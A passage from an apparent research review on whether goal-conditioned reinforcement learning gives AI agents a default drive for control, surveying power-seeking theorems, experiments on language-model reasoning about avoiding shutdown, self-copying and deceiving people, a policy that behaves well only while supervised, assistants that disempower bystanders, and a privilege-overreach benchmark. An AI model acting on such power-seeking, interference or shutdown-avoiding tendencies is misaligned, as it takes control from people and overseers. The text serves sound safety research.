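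One of their experiments compared agents that exercise control with agents that seek it. The first kind learned to choose the actions that carry the most information from wherever they were. The second learned to go to the cells with the most empowerment. Both kinds learned new goals faster than an untrained agent, and the second kind learned fastest. This supports the idea that seeking control is good preparation for an unknown goal. But the experiment had no agents pre-trained with another reward, such as one for novelty, so the advantage may not be specific to empowerment.

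The experiment shows that a preference for control can make goals easier to learn. Because these agents got that preference from the pre-training reward, the experiment doesn't show that learning goals produces it. Schneider and colleagues didn't test whether, after fine-tuning, the agents still favoured highly empowered cells when they could reach a goal equally well without them.

### Preferences that training did not specify

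Agents can acquire preferences that their training did not require. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Some agents trained on one object, and others trained on one object and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

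The agents chose consistently, even though training had not rewarded consistency. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often, with 90 per cent accuracy on pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape usually affected choices more than colour did, and agents kept valuing features of the first object they trained on after training on a second. A stable preference can therefore be left over from training, whether or not it serves a purpose.

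Of the 2026 experiments found so far, this one also comes closest to comparing narrow and broad training. Brown and Young report that agents whose training objects had more distinct features later pursued more kinds of object. However, no agent trained on more than two objects, and agents with two training stages had twice as many training steps as those with one. The experiment also measured which objects the agents pursued, not whether they preferred having more options. None of the experiments found isolates the effect of training breadth on a preference for control.

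*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think at 16 stages of its training, most of them during reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The study used 76 prompts about matters such as the model avoiding shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. A second language model judged whether each reply contained reasoning of this kind. The share that did was 25 per cent before preference training and the reinforcement learning that followed it, rose to 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 12 per cent by the end.

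The final fall is some evidence against a steady increase. The peak is less certain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of replies there, compared with 88 per cent at the end. Alparslan and colleagues limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which is tight for a model that reasons at length, so some replies may have ended before the model reached a plan. They also measured what the model wrote, not what it chose to do, and didn't vary the breadth of its training tasks.

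In small gridworlds, researchers can directly measure the incentive to seek power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites POWERplay, a set of tools that Gladstone AI released in 2022 for this purpose. But the incentive is a property of the problem the agent faces, and a trained agent may not respond to it.

### A proposed test for a drive

The test proposed here has no results yet. It adds the seventh room to the six-room map, at the same distance from L and R. The agent trains with all seven rooms as goals.

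| What the agent knows at S | How often it enters R without a drive | How often it enters R with a weak drive for control |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal, drawn evenly from the original six rooms | 67% | 67% |
| Only that the goal is one of those six, and that it will learn which after its first move | 100% | 100% |
| That its goal is the seventh room | Any share is optimal | 100% |

Here, a weak drive is one that determines which of several equally good routes the agent takes but never makes it miss its goal. Such a drive could show up only in the last row.

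Even there, an agent with no drive may enter R every time, because it has to break the tie somehow. A thousand episodes with one agent count as a single observation, so the test needs many separately trained agents. If ten agents each settled on a branch at random, nine or more would choose R only about 1 per cent of the time.

The main difficulty is that the agent may favour R even without a drive for empowerment. With evenly drawn goals, it enters R more often during training, which could create a preference in two ways. First, the agent could become better at finding the seventh room from R. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time from R and 80 per cent from L, R is the better route to that goal. To check for this, the experimenter can start the agent in each branch and compare its success rates and travel times. Second, the agent could form a habit, because the same network chooses the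 first move for every goal. Since R is usually the right choice, the network may lean towards it even when both branches serve the goal equally well.

The simplest way to balance the visits is to change the goal prior. If, apart from the seventh room, A and B each had probability 1/4 and the other four rooms 1/8 each, the agent would enter both branches equally often. But an agent still waiting for its goal would then do equally well through either branch, so this version of the test would not detect a preference for protecting its chance of reaching later goals, even if the agent had learned one.

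Closing doors can balance the visits while keeping the six original rooms equally likely. Suppose the agent can see which doors from S to the branches are open, and trains on the following mixture.

| Goal | Share of episodes | Closed door | Branch the agent enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 20% | None | L |
| C, D, E or F | 20% | None | R |
| C, D, E or F | 20% | Door to L | R |
| Seventh room | 30% | Door to R | L |
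| Seventh room | 10% | Door to L | R |

A successful agent enters each branch in half of all episodes, and also in half of the episodes where both doors are open. It practises reaching the seventh room mainly through L. But R leads to five rooms and L to three, and an agent that learned its goal only after the first move would succeed 80 per cent of the time through R and 60 per cent through L. If agents trained this way still chose R for the seventh room when both doors were open, the number of visits to each branch could not easily explain that choice.

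Half of the agents should train on a map with the branches swapped, so that the larger one is on the left. This would expose a program that breaks ties by always picking the first action on its list. Many algorithms give a bonus for random actions, which could favour R in a tie if it offers more actions. Both branches should therefore have the same number of actions, including the same number that lead to the seventh room.

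A harmless habit can last while the routes are equal, because training does not discourage it. The experimenter could make the route through R one step longer and continue training. With γ = 0.9, entering R would then reduce the value of success by 10 per cent, so training would discourage the habit. If the agent still entered R, that would be much stronger evidence of a drive. Training might also remove a weak drive, so the reduction should start small.

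To test whether breadth matters, researchers could train separate groups of agents on different numbers of goals, with equal training time, equal visits to each branch and equal practice at reaching the seventh room. If broad training creates a drive for empowerment, the preference for R should grow with the number of goals. Another group should receive a small explicit reward for empowerment, to confirm that the test can detect such a drive.

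A similar test for language-model agents could use the login page from the case study. The agent would get a task that it could complete equally well on a public page or through the administrator's account, and the experimenter would record how often it logged in. Each session should contain only one task, since an agent that expects more tasks may log in to prepare for them.

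## From the training objective to a default drive for control

Until someone runs such tests, the case for a default drive, one that appears without any reward for control, rests on an argument with five steps:

1. The training objective gives more value to states that keep more goals attainable.
2. The learning signal reaches the actions that the agent takes before it knows its goal.
3. From those actions, the policy learns a general tendency to keep goals attainable, and not just a separate habit for each situation.
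4. The tendency persists when the agent knows its goal.
5. In open environments, the options that the agent favours include control over resources or other agents.

The argument fails if any step fails, and mathematics can settle only some of them.

| Step | What can settle it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| The objective values open goals | Mathematics | True if the agent learns its goal late but in time to use it, false if it knows the goal from the start |
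| The signal reaches early actions | Mathematics for the incentive, experiment for whether the agent learns from it | Depends on where the designer cuts off the return |
| The policy learns a general tendency | Experiment | Untested |
| The tendency persists under a known goal | Experiment | Untested |
| The options include control over others | Mathematics in simple models, experiment elsewhere | Depends on the environment and on what the goals mention |

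The first step follows from Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli's theorem about an agent that waits for its reward function. Even when the return includes rewards received after the wait, the agent may fail to learn to prepare, as happened with the robots in CRONOS.

### One network for every goal

The argument is most plausible for a deployed assistant, which waits for instructions from users who change their minds. If a designer trains it under the same conditions, with one return for a whole stream of requests, the first two steps hold and the assistant learns to gather information, tools and permissions while it waits. The same network also chooses its actions once a request is clear, so it may keep gathering them even when the request doesn't require it.

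Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli mention a view of reward that would make a default drive for control more likely. On this view, reward reinforces whatever computation led to it in the past, rather than becoming the agent's goal. A computation that favours keeping options open could then stay active even when the agent's goal doesn't require it.

Training corrects such a tendency only to the extent that it reduces reward. Suppose that the agent on the six-room map learns its goal before its first move in half of the episodes and after it in the other half. It succeeds two-thirds of the time if it always enters R, and five-sixths of the time if it uses the goal for its first move whenever it can, so training strongly favours telling the two situations apart. But if the tendency only makes the agent's route one step too long in one episode out of 100, it reduces the average return by about 0.1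 per cent with γ = 0.9, and training could easily fail to correct it. Training should therefore remove a crude drive for control, but a slight one might survive.

An agent that knows its current goal may still have reason to keep its options open, because it may not know whether that goal is final. In the earlier calculation, even a small chance of a new goal made R the better way to the seventh room. But an agent that enters R for this reason is preparing for a change of goal. Its preference for R would count as a drive only if it remained when the agent had good evidence that no change was coming.

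Keeping options open also takes time, and an agent under time pressure learns to avoid detours. But a detour can take much less effort than it saves. In one of the tests by Dhakal and colleagues, a robot had to move a white block out of a red region to make room for another block. A robot that planned one task at a time put the white block in a blue region, then had to move it again because the next task needed that space. A robot that anticipated later tasks spent slightly more effort to put the block in the white region straight away. A general habit of making small detours could save effort overall if training contains many cases like this, but not if most tasks come alone.

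The most serious objection is that a learner can condition its behavior on whether its goal is settled. It can prepare while it waits and stop once it has a final instruction, and nothing forces it to act the same way in both cases. But this requires a reliable sign that the goal is settled, and deployment may not provide the signs that training did. An assistant that learned to prepare whenever a conversation could continue might prepare all the time if its conversations never clearly end.

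*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a more worrying way for a tendency to survive training. A policy with broad, misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn reward, which would reinforce those goals, and after training it would seek power more directly. This could explain how a drive persists, but it assumes the policy already has such goals and doesn't show that training on many goals would create them.

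The OLMo-3 results fit the case against a little better. Alparslan and colleagues found that the share of replies with power-seeking reasoning had already risen to 38 per cent during preference training, before reinforcement learning began. In a preliminary test of a larger model (32 billion parameters), they compared only the start and end points, and the share fell from 36 to 22 per cent. In reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, the model usually sees the whole task at the start and gives one answer to be checked, so it has little reason to keep options open. That might help explain the fall, but nobody has compared this kind of training with training in which part of the task arrives late.

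### When positions can be ranked by power

Philosophers have examined a more general claim, that power is useful for so many final goals that most agents will pursue it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. The agent chooses among positions, each offering a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). In the simplest case, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does, plus some others.

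Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the position with more power in this sense. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. He argues that this applies to survival, because an agent that survives can usually still do nothing, and to free information, because the agent can always ignore it.

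On the six-room map, S offers every lottery over the final rooms that L or R offers. Neither L nor R offers all of the other's lotteries, but R offers a copy of L's with the rooms relabelled. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then at least as likely to choose R as L. Turner and colleagues proved a similar result for reward functions.

But he also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. We can adapt the example in his proof to the six rooms. Suppose the agent must choose between two machines. The exclusion machine lets it rule out one room and then sends it to one of the other five at random. The steering machine lets it pick a room and sends it there with probability 3/8, and to each of the other five with probability 1/8.

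| Measure | Exclusion machine | Steering machine |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility if five rooms are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Expected utility if one room is worth 1 and five are worth 0 | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| Empowerment | 0.26 bits | 0.18 bits |

We can't predict which machine an agent will prefer without knowing how easy it is to please. An agent that is easy to please wants the power to avoid the worst room, while one that is hard to please wants the power to reach the best room.

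Goal-conditioned training supplies the missing information. An agent whose goal is a single room prefers the steering machine, because no other room satisfies its goal. An agent that will learn such a goal after choosing also prefers the steering machine, but one that maximised empowerment would choose the exclusion machine. So even if training on many goals produced a general tendency to prepare for such goals, the tendency would not always favour the position with the most empowerment.

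Tarsney thinks that convergence on power predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Having that power is close to the best possible position under any utility function, so most agents would want it unless their prospects were already good or the downsides of pursuing it were very large. He expects convergence to predict relatively little in a world where many actors limit one another and pursuing power is risky.

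### Useful power and pursued power

Even when power would help an agent, it may not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about AI risk often run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
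- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The mathematics of open goals supports Goal Realization, but whether Goal Pursuit holds depends on what the policy learns. Even all five steps together would not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because they don't show how much control the agent would seek or what it would sacrifice to get it.

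The best reply is that Thorstad's restraint comes from values that a goal-conditioned agent may lack. If neither its goals nor its rewards mention other people, training gives it no reason to care about them. This reply works well for an agent trained from scratch in a gridworld, but less well for a language model, which has learned much about human values from text. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused. Its answer is evidence that it recognises the problem, but only weak evidence of how an agent would act during a long task.

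Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to move from the claim that power is useful to a prediction of how a trained agent will behave. They assume that the agent learns a reward function, drawn at random from all those that would explain its behaviour in training, and then faces a new situation where it can shut down or continue. Suppose a reward function makes shutting down the best choice. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting makes continuing better, without changing the agent's behaviour in training. If there are n such states, at least n out of every n + 1 of these reward functions favour continuing, which is 90 per cent when n is nine.

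The proof also needs a high discount factor, rewards that are never negative, and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. But the random draw matters most, and Thorstad rejects arguments that count the values an agent could have. He would help an old lady across the street, and it isn't luck that he doesn't want to harm her, even though there are many crimes he could commit against her. Training likewise shapes an agent's values, so we can't infer much about them from the number of alternatives.

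He also reverses the counting argument by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour going there. So either the danger is easy to avoid, or the number of states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent will do.

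Goal-conditioned training partly answers both points. The goals vary during training because the designer draws them from p(g), so a count over goals is also a frequency in training. States in Dreamland don't count unless they serve as goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) also shows that the counting requires only a retargetable decision procedure, not optimal behaviour. Retargetable roughly means that changing the procedure's parameters can redirect its choices towards the larger set of options. A competent goal-conditioned policy is retargetable by design, because a new goal sends it somewhere else.

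However, this explains only why the policy enters R for most goals, not why it would prefer R under any single goal. Turner and colleagues left it to future work to extend the argument from optimal policies to learned ones.

### Keeping options open as caution

Some researchers want agents to keep options open, because an agent that preserves its ability to do other tasks will avoid breaking things. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, proposes an extra reward for this purpose. The reward is proportional to K, the average of γⁿ over possible next goals, where n is the number of steps to each. An agent that breaks a vase loses reward because it can no longer reach any goal that involves an intact vase.

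The same reward can give the agent a reason to interfere with other people. Suppose the agent is at S and someone is about to lock the door to L permanently. With γ = 0.9 and six equally likely goals, K is 0.81 with the door open and 0.54 with it locked. An agent rewarded with K would therefore try to stop the person. An agent that maximised empowerment would too, because locking the door lowers its empowerment from 2.58 to 2 bits. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues call this an interference incentive. In their example, a person in a restaurant is about to eat sushi, and the agent takes it away because some possible future goal might involve it.

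Their solution compares the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. With deterministic moves, if the imaginary agent needs n′ steps to reach a goal, the reward for that goal becomes γ^max(n, n′). Goals that would have been lost anyway no longer count. On the map, if the door would be locked by default, the reward is 0.54 whether or not the agent intervenes, so the agent has no reason to intervene.

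The tests used small gridworlds. The agent had to pass a conveyor belt carrying sushi, go round a vase, or push a box out of its way without trapping the box in a corner. The table shows the average number of unwanted events per episode, with the rewards calculated exactly.

| Extra reward | Taking the sushi | Breaking the vase | Trapping the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
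| Future goals | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Future goals, compared with the default | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the agent for returning to the start fails with the box because every way past it is irreversible, so the agent gains nothing by choosing the less harmful one. When a neural network estimated the future-goal reward, comparing with the default reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 events per episode. The agent still broke the vase in about one episode in eight.

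The proof that the comparison removes the interference incentive covers only deterministic worlds, and the designer has to supply the default policy. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues also don't know how to make the same correction for empowerment. A penalty for losing empowerment would miss some damage, because an agent could offset the options it lost by breaking a vase with those it gained by saving the sushi.

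Caution and control-seeking can therefore come from the same reward. The reward makes an agent careful when its own clumsiness is the main threat to its options, but makes it interfere with other people when they are the main threat. An experiment in which an agent preserves its options around vases and boxes is no evidence that it would leave people alone.

### Options at other people's expense

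An agent's power doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They are all so deferential that any of them could get any toppings just by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and don't defer, an agent can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures this kind of loss. An assistant moves boxes around a five-by-five grid to help a simulated user, while a bystander pursues goals of its own. One version of the assistant learns to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps. Another infers the user's goal and acts on it. An assistant disempowers the bystander if it leaves the bystander with less effective empowerment than an assistant acting at random would. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts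 per row.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the layouts with the largest losses, assistants stood on the bystander's goal, narrowed its path with boxes, or left it trapped in a corner that the user never needed. The goal-inferring assistant may have frozen the bystander because its movements interfered with what the user seemed to want. The other assistant had less reason to, because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. The 27 per cent figure may make the results look better than they were if the random assistant used for comparison also sometimes froze the bystander.

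Neither assistant sought empowerment for itself, so these results aren't evidence about whether a policy learns a general drive for it. They show that an assistant can take control away from others without such a drive. An assistant that knows exactly what its user wants can take control from the bystander because the bystander is in the way. More ability to intervene made this worse under one objective but not under the other.

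Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective raised that empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the first kind of assistant disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward, and the designer has to decide how much weight to give each person.

Other agents can also be a source of options. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might close off some of an agent's options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. The grids can't test this because the bystander never does anything useful for the user. An agent that depends on people for repairs, information or trade has a reason to preserve their abilities, but only for as long as it needs them.

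*SysAdmin* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether a language model takes more control than its task requires. The model acts as an autonomous system administrator that should use as few privileges as possible. The benchmark defines the minimum resources and permissions for each task and treats attempts to exceed them as a sign of power-seeking. The model isn't instructed to exceed them. This comes close to testing whether a tendency to seek control persists when the goal is known. As with the login test, the experimenter would also have to make sure that the model isn't preparing for another task.
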